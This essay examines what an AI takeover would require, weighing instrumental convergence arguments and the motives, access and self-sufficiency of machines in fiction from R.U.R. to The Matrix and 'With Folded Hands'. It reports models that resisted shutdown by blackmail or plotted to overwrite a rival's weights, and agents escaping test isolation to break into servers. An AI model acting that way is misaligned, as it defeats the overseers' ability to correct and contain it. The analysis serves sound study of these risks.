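# What an AI takeover would require, in science fiction and in serious analysis

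## What counts as a takeover, and what a condition for one is

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting power over the course of the world against people's wishes. Science fiction writers have told versions of this story since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), from which the word "robot" comes, and over the past two decades philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether anything like it could happen. This report covers what would have to be true for AI to take power from humanity, and what more would have to be true for it to kill everyone.

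Killing everyone is much harder than taking control, and much confusion comes from arguing about both under one name. In a takeover, power changes hands, but no one has to die. For example, AI systems that run the world's banks and armed forces might stop taking orders from governments, and no government could make them start again. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose any meaningful influence over the future. A takeover would usually cause it, but other things might too. The philosopher Adam Bales mentions two in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). A small group of people could use AI to seize power from everyone else, or the spread of AI could make the world too complicated for people to understand well enough to steer.

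Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and technology with some people surviving, for example when an attack disables electricity grids for so long that food stops reaching cities. The machines might well lose power too, in which case nobody would have taken over. Extinction is the death of every human. An AI would cause it if it covered the planet's farmland with power plants and left nobody anything to eat. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be the worst in history, but some eighty million people would still be alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats collapse and literal extinction as separate endpoints.

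Any of these could happen suddenly or gradually. Philosophers call a risk decisive if it strikes all at once and accumulative if it builds up slowly, but one catastrophe can have both phases. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of AI systems that gather power over a long time and then destroy humanity all at once.

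### Power over people and power to do things

Bales shows that AI can gain some kinds of power without humanity losing any, by distinguishing power over people from power to do things. Power over somebody is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things comes from resources such as money, factories and computers. Bales calls power over people domination when it is illegitimate, and domination always has a loser. An honourable basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the players consent and the coach acts for their good. Power to do things can grow without anyone losing. For example, if a researcher finds a cure for cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before.

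The usual arguments for expecting AI to seek power are about the power to do things, which helps with almost any goal. Anyone who concludes directly from this that humans would lose power is using "power" in two senses.

Bales describes several ways to fill this gap. An AI might dominate people, using its wealth and technology to gain power over them, either for their labour or to stop them from interfering. Or it might take what they need, since easily won stocks of land and minerals are limited and theft can be easier than mining. People could then also suffer incapacitation, in which individuals lose the capacity to build decent lives for themselves, or disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say in how civilisation develops. Humanity can be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there,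 while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation without consulting them.

How much people lose depends heavily on how much the AI's goals demand. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might have a use for the world's farmland, but one that aims only to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute has none. Bales considers it an unsettled empirical question whether AI systems will come to have such open-ended goals.

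He also points out a difficulty with the idea that AI would rule people for their labour or for its own safety. An AI too weak to overpower people cannot rule them, while one strong enough to do so may need neither their work nor protection from them. Ruling people would benefit only an AI of intermediate strength, in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, and that zone may not exist. The argument from resources does not depend on it, because an AI could have a use for land whether or not the people living there are helpful or dangerous.

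### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome must follow once the condition holds. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient. People who disagree about AI takeover often agree on the relevant factors but not on which are necessary or sufficient. They may disagree, for instance, about whether great intelligence is enough by itself, is one of several requirements, or is not needed.

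Human-level AI can do roughly everything a skilled person can do at a computer. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) holds that AI need not be either to become an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

Bales ends his analysis with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment leans:

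- On goals: some AI systems will pursue goals, some of these goals will be vast in scope, humans will lack the control needed to keep them benign, and the goals will give reason to seek power.
- On means: these systems will be more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them a good deal of power.
- On circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists, force serves an AI better than peaceful cooperation, and AI systems will seek power in settings where their gain is somebody else's loss.

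He does not think disempowerment requires all ten, or that all ten together would make it certain. He finds the case relatively strong if they all hold, but considers the existing arguments for them speculative.

Others list requirements. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues from a series of premises that must all hold, and analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, name four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction. The form of the list determines what counts as a rebuttal. A series of premises is no more likely to hold than its least likely premise, and refuting one defeats the argument, though the outcome could still come about in another way. Refuting one of Bales's ten claims, by contrast, only makes disempowerment less likely.

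A condition can also be necessary for some kinds of extinction but not for takeover. One example is self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to keep themselves running and replace their hardware without human labour. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians. An AI with no robots to do that work could still rule, as long as it could get people to do it through pay, persuasion or fear. If it killed everyone, it would soon stop working, so an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and go on pursuing its aims. A system that was indifferent to its own future, or that killed everyone by accident, could cause extinction without being self-sufficient.

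### Misaligned aims and instrumental convergence

In films, an AI's motive for taking over tends to be hatred or ambition. Researchers mostly start from misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that, taken literally, this would include a system that placed slightly too much value on people's drinking green tea. Real cases so far are mostly mundane. In one experiment he cites, an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in surroundings full of keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

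A takeover requires an AI whose aims conflict with human interests on a far larger scale. The best-known reason to expect such a conflict, even from aims that look harmless, is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final aims have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which called these tendencies "drives" and claimed that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have them unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so shutdown is about the worst outcome for its goal, and it will act to prevent it. Extra resources also serve the goal, so the robot will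 try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal. It will do this without malice, because its goal gives no weight to the people it harms.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi, but he argues that it would still usually have reason to seek five things: its own survival, the preservation of its present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A modest goal need not limit the resources an agent seeks. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32, provided that checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

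Bostrom qualified the thesis. He argued that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks an efficient way to turn raw matter into something useful, or for one with rivals of similar strength, who may already have taken whatever was within reach. His strongest conclusions concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He also noted that knowing an agent has a reason to seek resources doesn't let anyone predict how it would get them.

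Thorstad raises a more basic objection, which is that the usual statements of the thesis conflate three claims. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue power. The third is that they will pursue it to a degree that, if they succeed, permanently disempowers humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI will take over needs the third claim, and showing that power is useful does not establish it.

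Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in work of 2021 that Thorstad examines in detail, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They define the agent's power in a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the present state, V(s, γ) is the total value of the agent's best plan from there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. E is an average over the rewards that the agent might turn out to have. Power in this sense is how well the agent can do, on average, across the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues prove that if state A offers a relabelled copy of all the options that state B offers, then A carries at least as much power as B for "most" rewards. "Most" means that at least as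 many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour A as favour B. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it offers very few options, and most shufflings favour staying on.

Thorstad disputes the conclusions drawn from the proof, not the proof itself. He argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of subduing humanity, and that counting options proves too much. If engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never return, the same theorem would imply that the agent would tend to enter it. So either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or the number of options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.

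Decision theory gives the thesis partial support. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and to keep its existing desires. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad's evidence about existing systems is weaker. He gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he concedes was far from the best, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the means. Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which one model plotted to replace a competitor's weights (the file of numbers that makes a model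 what it is) with its own, and another tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent its shutdown. They grant that convergence may not push an AI to destroy humanity, but their argument requires only that it make successful alignment somewhat less likely. They add that much may depend on how people treat the systems, since an AI whose makers routinely destroy and replace its kind, take its labour and frustrate its goals has more reason to seek power than one treated better. This limited version of the thesis seems right. It makes some conflict over shutdown and resources plausible for systems that pursue goals, but leaves open how far any of them would go.

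### Five questions for any scenario

A takeover would require more than a motive. Five questions, which apply to films as well as research papers, reveal the other requirements.

1. Why would the AI act? Its incentives are what it stands to gain or lose, by its own aims, from attacking people rather than trading with them or leaving them alone.
2. What can it do? Capability belongs to particular tasks. A system may be superb at breaking into computers and hopeless at running a mine.
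3. What can it reach? Access means the channels through which a system affects the world: tools, networks, money, machines, or people who act for it. It does not always stay within the limits that designers intend. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, in what was supposed to be isolation, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
4. What do humans do about it? They may fail to notice, or notice and disagree, or act together to stop, contain or defeat the AI, probably with the help of other AI systems still under their control.
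5. Can it go on without them? This is the question of self-sufficiency, and it bears far more on extinction than on takeover.

The answers affect one another. An AI can use a capability such as persuasion to gain access, and people who resist early can take access away. An AI that cannot keep its own power stations running would risk losing its electricity if it killed the people who can.

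## Stories in which machines make war on humanity

The Robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* make a version of that mistake when they kill the only people who might have taught them to make more Robots. The play is the oldest of five well-known works in which machines go to war with humanity. The others are a short story by Harlan Ellison, the films *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Each plot works only if the five questions have particular answers, which the writers often chose for dramatic reasons.

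### *R.U.R.* (1920)

The Robots of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* are not made of metal. A factory on a remote island mixes artificial flesh in a trough, spins nerves and veins by the mile, and sells the finished workers for $150 each. One Robot replaces two and a half people, and a factory that doesn't buy them cannot compete. (The details here come from Paul Selver's English version of 1923. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, Selver merged two Robot characters into one and considerably toned down the ending.)

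The Robots gain access to weapons in the ten years between the first and second acts. When workers in America revolt and smash Robots, people give the Robots guns to use against the workers, and governments then turn Robots into soldiers. By the time of the Robots' own revolt, they do most of the world's work and much of its fighting, so seizing the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships mostly requires them to stop taking orders.

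Hallemeier, one of the factory's managers, claims that Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. Other numbers in the play imply far fewer Robots. Dr Gall, the company's scientist, has altered a few hundred of them, which Busman, the business manager, puts at one in a million. That would make a few hundred million in all. In the epilogue, eight million Robots have died within a year and the last will be gone within twenty years, which suggests about 160 million. Nearly two billion people were alive when Čapek wrote, so by these estimates the Robots could be a minority, and they would win because they hold the weapons and the transport.

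The characters disagree about the motive. Gall blames himself. Helena Glory, a campaigner who wanted the Robots to have souls, persuaded him to change how he made some of them, and he thinks they now hate everything human. The Robots' leader, Radius, is one of those he changed, and tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Busman answers that a few hundred altered Robots don't matter. He blames "the number", because the demand for cheap labour made it certain that Robots would one day become stronger than people. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* reads this as the idea that machines might destroy humanity through "blind momentum and numbers". The Robots' numbers explain why they could win, but the plot still relies on Radius to explain why they attack.

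People see the danger and fail to act on it. Births have stopped, and universities petition for limits on production, but shareholders, manufacturers and governments all want more Robots. Gall says that people would stone anyone who demanded a halt. The managers plan to sail away on a gunboat with the only formula for making Robots and then dictate terms, but the Robots seize the gunboat first and surround the house. The managers then decide to trade the formula for their lives, but learn that Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory for good. The Robots storm the house and spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands.

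A year later the Robots have mined a billion tons of coal but cannot produce one new Robot, and Alquist knows nothing of the science of making them. The manifesto that began the war included an order to save the factories, railways and mines, so the Robots had thought about self-sufficiency but misjudged what it required. An AI might likewise attack too early if it wrongly believed it could already run without people. Čapek spares his Robots from extinction at the end, when two of them fall in love and Alquist calls them Adam and Eve.

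### "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967)

In Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, the Cold War has turned into a world war too complicated for human generals. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an "Allied Mastercomputer", or AM, to manage their weapons and troops. AM becomes conscious, links the three machines into one, and kills everyone except four men and a woman. It doesn't need to break into any systems, because the three governments have already connected their armed forces to it and installed vast amounts of its hardware underground.

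AM's motive is hatred. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes a speech in which AM says that the word "hate", engraved on every tiny fraction of its 387.44 million miles of circuits, would not express a billionth of what it feels. Ted, the narrator, believes AM hates people because they accidentally gave it a creative mind but no way to use it, since it can neither move about nor belong anywhere. It takes revenge by keeping the five alive and torturing them. According to LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, they are in their 109th year inside AM when the story opens.

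In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", nobody fights a war against the computer AM. It does not depend on human labour, because it maintains itself and discards its own obsolete parts. But it needs somebody to hate, and it cannot raise the dead. Ted realises this in an ice cavern, where he and Ellen kill the other three survivors with icicles before he kills her too. AM then turns Ted, the last human alive, into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot kill itself.

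### *The Terminator* (1984)

Skynet, the machine in James Cameron's *The Terminator*, also begins as a military computer. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, says it was part of the American defence network, connected to everything and trusted to run it all. It came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. A nuclear war followed, and machines rounded up the survivors.

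Cameron explained little in the first film about why Skynet felt threatened, but he gave the reason in *Terminator 2* (1991). The government removes human decisions from strategic defence, and Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires American missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian reply will destroy its enemies at home. Three billion people die. Like Omohundro's chess robot, Skynet resists being switched off, but it has nuclear weapons. The plot needs both the weapons and the attempted shutdown. Without weapons, Skynet would have lost its power supply within minutes, and it might have had no reason to fire first if nobody had tried to switch it off.

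Skynet also gets much of its firepower by provoking Russia into launching missiles that Skynet doesn't control. An AI with access to one country's weapons could use another's in the same way.

The story gives much less detail about how Skynet survives its own war. Reese mentions automated factories that build patrol machines, and prisoners whom the machines kept alive to load bodies. But a nuclear exchange would have wrecked the power stations, mines and chip plants that a computer in 1997 relied on and killed the people who ran them. Viewers never learn how Skynet replaced either, and research on machines' need for human labour suggests doing so would be one of its hardest problems.

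The humans win in the end. John Connor, a resistance leader, teaches prisoners to storm the camps, and by 2029 his army has smashed Skynet's defences. Only after this defeat, Skynet sends a robot covered in living flesh back to 1984 to murder Connor's mother before he is born.

### *The Matrix* (1999) and "The Second Renaissance" (2003)

In *The Matrix* the machines have already won, and most people do not know it. They lie in pods from birth while a computer simulation, the Matrix, gives them the experience of ordinary life in 1999. Morpheus, who leads a rebel crew, explains that humans darkened the sky during the war because the machines ran on solar power. The machines responded by growing people and using their bodies as a source of energy.

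The human power plant in The Matrix would not work. Morpheus says that a body produces more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery and more than 25,000 British thermal units of heat, but voltage is not a measure of energy, and he doesn't say how long the body takes to produce that heat. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, or roughly 8,000 British thermal units a day, all of which comes from food. No crops grow under the dark sky, and the machines feed the living on the liquefied dead. But a corpse holds at most a few months' worth of food, and a person eats for decades, so each generation would be far smaller than the last.

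Very little of the heat would be usable anyway. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a body at 310 kelvin (37 °C) in a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C), that comes to about 5.5 per cent, so a 100-watt person would yield 5 or 6 watts. The machines would do better to burn the food. Morpheus also mentions that they have "a form of fusion", in which case they have no use for the people at all. The weakest point in the plot is therefore the reason why anyone is still alive. In a sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the program that designed the Matrix says that the machines would accept a lower level of survival without humans, which turns a need into a preference.

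In *The Matrix*, Morpheus admits that nobody knows who struck first. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in the animated collection *The Animatrix* (2003), tells how the war began and portrays the machines sympathetically. A household robot kills an owner who wants to scrap it, and says at its trial that it did not want to die. Governments order the destruction of its whole model line. The surviving machines found a country, Zero One, whose good, cheap products send human economies into decline. The other nations blockade it, refuse it membership of the United Nations, and bomb it with nuclear weapons. The machines survive because they tolerate heat and radiation better than people do, and they go on to win the war.

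This makes the conflict a war over trade and recognition. The machines fight mostly in self-defence, and their capability comes from industry. They don't need to seize access to human systems, because they have their own territory, factories and army. The war also requires people to refuse a peace that the machines have offered. Afterwards, human resistance depends on Zion, a single underground city, and Neo, who can break the rules of the simulation. The trilogy ends with only a truce, which Neo secures because a rogue program threatens both sides.

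### *Battlestar Galactica* (2004)

The 2004 series Battlestar Galactica, which opens with a 2003 miniseries, begins forty years after a first war between humans and robots called Cylons. The people of twelve planets had built the Cylons as servants and soldiers, and the Cylons rebelled. The two sides agreed to an armistice, and the Cylons left to live on their own. They return with new models that look exactly like people and destroy all twelve planets with nuclear weapons in about a day. Roughly fifty thousand people survive out of billions.

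Their access comes through software. Gaius Baltar, a celebrated scientist, gives his lover the run of the defence ministry's computers without knowing that she is a Cylon. She helps him write a navigation program for the fleet and leaves hidden ways into it. When the attack comes, the Cylons use these to switch off warships and fighters before they can fire a shot. The method works because nearly every ship runs the same program. The *Galactica* is fifty years old and about to become a museum, and its commander, William Adama, who remembers the first war, has never allowed networked computers on board. It survives along with its equally old fighters. (A second warship, whose network happened to be down for repairs, turns up later.)

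Laura Roslin, an education minister who becomes president because everyone ahead of her in the line of succession is dead, persuades Adama that the war is over and that the survivors should flee rather than fight. The Cylons make war because they resent their past servitude and believe that God has chosen them to replace a sinful humanity.

Of the five works, *Battlestar Galactica* deals best with self-sufficiency. The Cylons have spent forty years running their own industry far from any human, and when one of the new humanlike models dies, its mind passes into another body. But these models cannot have children, a weakness much like that of Čapek's Robots. In the second season the Cylons imprison women to breed with them, so they have a use for the people they set out to exterminate.

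| Work | Motive | Capability | Access | Human response | Can the machines go on alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Hatred; wish to rule | All kinds of work, and soldiering | Guns, ships, railways, telegraphs | Ignore warnings, hope to bargain, lose | For about twenty years |
| "I Have No Mouth" | Hatred of its makers | Running a world war | Three powers' weapons | None; five prisoners remain | Yes |
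| *The Terminator* | Fear of people and of shutdown | Strategy, robotics, time travel | American nuclear weapons | An army forms and wins | Yes, but the story doesn't explain how |
| *The Matrix* | Self-defence after a failed peace | Industry, war, simulation | Their own country and army | Darken the sky; one city holds out | They claim to need body heat |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Grievance and religion | Infiltration, hacking, nuclear war | Hidden ways into the fleet's software | Flee behind one old ship | Yes, but without children |

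### Why the war has to be winnable

Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* lists *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and the Cylons among many versions of a scenario in which a master race of intelligent robots sets out to destroy humanity. The scenario is popular partly because drama needs nearly matched opponents to keep the audience wondering who will win. Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) quotes a 2002 passage in which Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film about humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but not much fun to watch.

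Sudden defeats do happen in these stories, but mostly off stage. Reese describes the nuclear war in a few sentences, and Ted covers the death of nearly everyone in a paragraph. The writers then have to weaken the machines before the plot can start. Skynet kills three billion people in a day, but sends only one Terminator to kill Sarah Connor. The programs that police the Matrix must obey the rules of a simulated world, which Neo can learn to break. The Cylons overlook an old warship that is being turned into a museum. Making the enemies visible also helps the plot, since a hero can shoot a robot but can't do much on screen about a corrupted database.

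Hatred and fear make better drama than indifference, because a machine that hates can threaten, gloat and argue, and people can provoke it or plead with it. A machine that only wanted the land would have no reason to talk to them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun object that *The Terminator* gives a machine a will to dominate that intelligence alone would not produce.

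A grievance also makes people partly responsible for the war. In all five works, humans enslaved, armed or attacked the machines before the machines turned on them. Adama asks in a speech whether humanity deserves to survive, and a Cylon later reminds him of the question. When London critics discussed *R.U.R.* in 1924, Čapek replied that they were paying too much attention to the Robots and that he was "much more interested in men". Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* reproduces his reply.

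Scholars find the same mixture of wish and guilt in many stories beyond these five. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will gratify their desires but fear that people will then no longer need one another. They also hope for power over others, called dominance in the paper, but fear an uprising. Whether a hope gives way to its fear depends on whether people keep control of the machines. *R.U.R.* moves from a life without work to redundancy and then to uprising. Governments build AM and Skynet to win a war, so both stories begin with the hope for dominance.

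In a lecture, Dihal suggests that the hope so easily turns into the fear because intelligent machines would need humanlike qualities to do what people want, and those qualities would also let them refuse. A soldier able to improvise, for example, may also have opinions about whom to fight. The hope is ancient and did not always come with the fear. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces the "killer robot" back to Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC whose job was to throw boulders at invaders of Crete.

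Dihal's argument explains fiction better than it explains real machines. A system might refuse an order or resist shutdown without the resentment a human slave would feel, and the argument doesn't imply that it would want a war.

*R.U.R.* and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" do not easily fit the claim that drama needs a war people can win, because people lose in both. *R.U.R.* fits it better than the ending suggests. The besieged managers have an electric fence, and they believe they can bargain their way out with the formula, which the Robots need. The audience has already watched Helena burn it, so the suspense comes from waiting for the others to find out.

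Ellison's story does not fit this rule, because its humans never had a chance and the war is over before the first page. The story works because AM wants something that only living people can give it, and Ted can take that away. So the rule needs to be broader. The stronger side must want something that the weaker side can withhold or destroy. A war that looks winnable is the most common way to meet this condition, but in the other works the machines also want something else from humans. The Robots want the formula, the machines in *The Matrix* want bodies, and the Cylons want children.

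This also explains why so many people survive in these stories. A writer would have very little to write about if the AI needed nothing from people and had no serious weakness.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about the danger from superintelligence since the early 2000s, found that people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in reply more than half the time. He called this the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces his first use of the phrase to a 2003 talk. People treat the films as historical cases and ask whether history will repeat itself, though few believe that the films are prophecies. As Yudkowsky notes, nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997.

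He makes two main arguments against this. The first is that a story cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster may say that an AI has a 30 per cent chance of behaving one way and a 20 per cent chance of behaving another, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, have only about a one in nine chance of all coming true.

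The second is about where a hypothesis comes from. Yudkowsky compares the plot of *The Matrix* to a 100-bit proposition, one of 2^100 possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates, so it takes 98 bits to narrow them to four and only two more to pick one. Almost all the evidence is needed to produce the shortlist. Somebody who begins by asking whether AI will put people in pods has skipped that step, because they took the possibility from a film instead of reaching it through evidence.

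People who start from *The Matrix* picture robot armies beating humans after a long struggle, and ask who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI might have, or how much depends on the way it starts out. Cave and Dihal also worry that such pictures, which may be far from the real technology, can still influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it.

The argument is sound, but it also applies to the picture Yudkowsky prefers, in which a superintelligence wins by snapping its "nanotechnological fingers" rather than by sending out marching armies. Nobody has observed that either. A film doesn't make a quick victory more or less likely, so anyone who expects one has to argue for it from what is known about intelligence and machines.

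## Stories in which people hand over control

A machine does not need to win a war if people have already put it in charge. Samuel Butler, E. M. Forster, Jack Williamson, Isaac Asimov and D. F. Jones all wrote stories on this theme between 1863 and 1966. Few of their machines are malicious. People usually put them in charge for sensible reasons, such as comfort, safety or peace, and the trouble starts when they want control back.

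### Destroying the machines in advance

In 1863 Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote a letter as Cellarius to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press. In the letter, headed *Darwin Among the Machines*, he argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth. People keep and improve the machines that are useful to them, he wrote, and this does for machines what natural selection does for animals. In his account, people give machines power without ever deciding to. Each improvement suits its owner, and every year more people spend their lives tending machinery.

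Butler thought people would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than before, because the machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. If humanity died out, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse". This is an early version of the point about self-sufficiency. Butler saw that this dependence would protect people only until machines could reproduce, and machinery was already helping to make machinery.

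He nevertheless called for "war to the death" against every machine, at once and without exceptions. He argued that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. The letter is partly a joke, and this last inference skips a step. People couldn't give up wheat either, but wheat doesn't rule them, because dependence becomes subjection only when somebody or something can use it to get its way.

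In a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. The novel describes a remote country that carried out a milder version of the proposal. Centuries before the narrator arrives, a professor persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would one day supplant them. He admitted that the machines of his time were harmless, but they were improving far faster than any animal ever had, and he wanted to act while people still could. He did not want to destroy everything, because people without any tools or clothes would die out within weeks. After long argument, the Erewhonians destroyed all machinery invented in the previous 271 years and banned new inventions. A civil war over the question is said to have killed half the population. A magistrate is horrified to find that the narrator has a watch.

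The policy works, at a dreadful price, because the Erewhonians can still farm, weave and build with what is left.

### Comfort, and the loss of the way out

Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines people who waited too long to take back control. They live underground in identical hexagonal rooms, where the Machine supplies air, food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. It was built to make life comfortable, by designers who are long dead. A Central Committee governs in the Machine's name, but Forster says the Committee doesn't cause the great changes, just as kings didn't cause the wars of the imperial age. It yields to pressures whose origin nobody knows.

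It is hard to say whether the Machine wants anything. Kuno, a young man who climbs to the surface without a permit, tells his mother Vashti that "we cannot make it do our will now". Long white worms, part of the Mending Apparatus, drag him back underground, and he says that one of them killed a woman who came to help him. But the worms also carry off brushwood and bundles of fern, so they may only be clearing the area around a hole.

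In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people gradually lose the ability to refuse the Machine's control. After a Great Rebellion, the authorities left the rebels' bones around the exits as a warning. Officials kill babies who seem likely to grow up strong, because strong people would be unhappy living in the rooms. Later the Committee abolishes the respirators people need to survive outside, and hardly anyone minds because they now consider going outside vulgar. By then each worker understands a small part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. Researchers now debate a less literal version of this process, called gradual disempowerment.

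When faults appear in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti complains about her music to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. It promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, which accepts no personal complaints. Listeners get used to the noise. Then the beds fail to arrive, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. As the lights dim, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn about the central power station in France. Soon afterwards communication stops everywhere, then the light and air fail, and the people underground die.

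The Machine kills the people who depend on it by breaking down, and a more reliable one would have kept them alive and helpless indefinitely. In this report's terms, Forster describes disempowerment followed by collapse. The collapse is not extinction if Kuno is right that people are living on the surface, in the mist and ferns.

### Help that nobody can refuse

People decline quickly in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, walks home one afternoon past a shop that was not there the week before. It offers sleek black robots called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids require no down payment and send a unit to every home for a free trial.

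The next morning a humanoid asks Underhill to sign his property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. When he says he would rather keep his business, it tells him, "You have no choice, really." It doesn't threaten him, and even suggests that he consult a lawyer. But by the end of the day one of his salesmen has quit, because the salesman's humanoid told him he doesn't have to work, and a customer has returned an android bought last week. The bank, impressed by the Institute's large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. The trucking company has already signed itself over, and when he drives through a red light, a humanoid rather than a policeman pulls him over.

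Underhill can still refuse to sign, but he can't stop others from signing. Each household gives up almost nothing by accepting a free trial, but each acceptance leaves the remaining households with fewer human customers, employers and lenders. By the time a person sees what is happening, refusing alone achieves little. The Erewhonians could decide together, through politics and then war, while machines were still worse than people at most things. Underhill's neighbours decide one at a time, within days, and the humanoids are already better than they are at everything.

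Underhill's lodger, Sledge, originally gave the humanoids their power. He invented them on a distant planet after a war fought with weapons that his discoveries had made possible, because he wanted to protect people from one another. He feared that somebody would turn the humanoids into soldiers, so he built their central brain so that no human could tamper with it. As a result, Sledge can't alter it either, and he has spent nearly fifty years running from the humanoids.

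The humanoids mean no harm, and the Directive allows them to injure a person only to prevent a greater injury to somebody else. But they define harm broadly. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, which covers a volume containing both the story and the later novel, sums up the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new. Unhappiness counts as harm too. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes how the humanoids operate on the brains of people who resent their protection, removing both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. Sledge tries to destroy the central brain from Underhill's garage apartment and fails. After the humanoids operate on him, he is cheerful and thinks he imagined inventing them. Underhill hastily assures them that he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

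### Machines that manage the economy

Troynovant also points out that the Prime Directive makes much the same demands as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from which Asimov drew a far more cheerful conclusion. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

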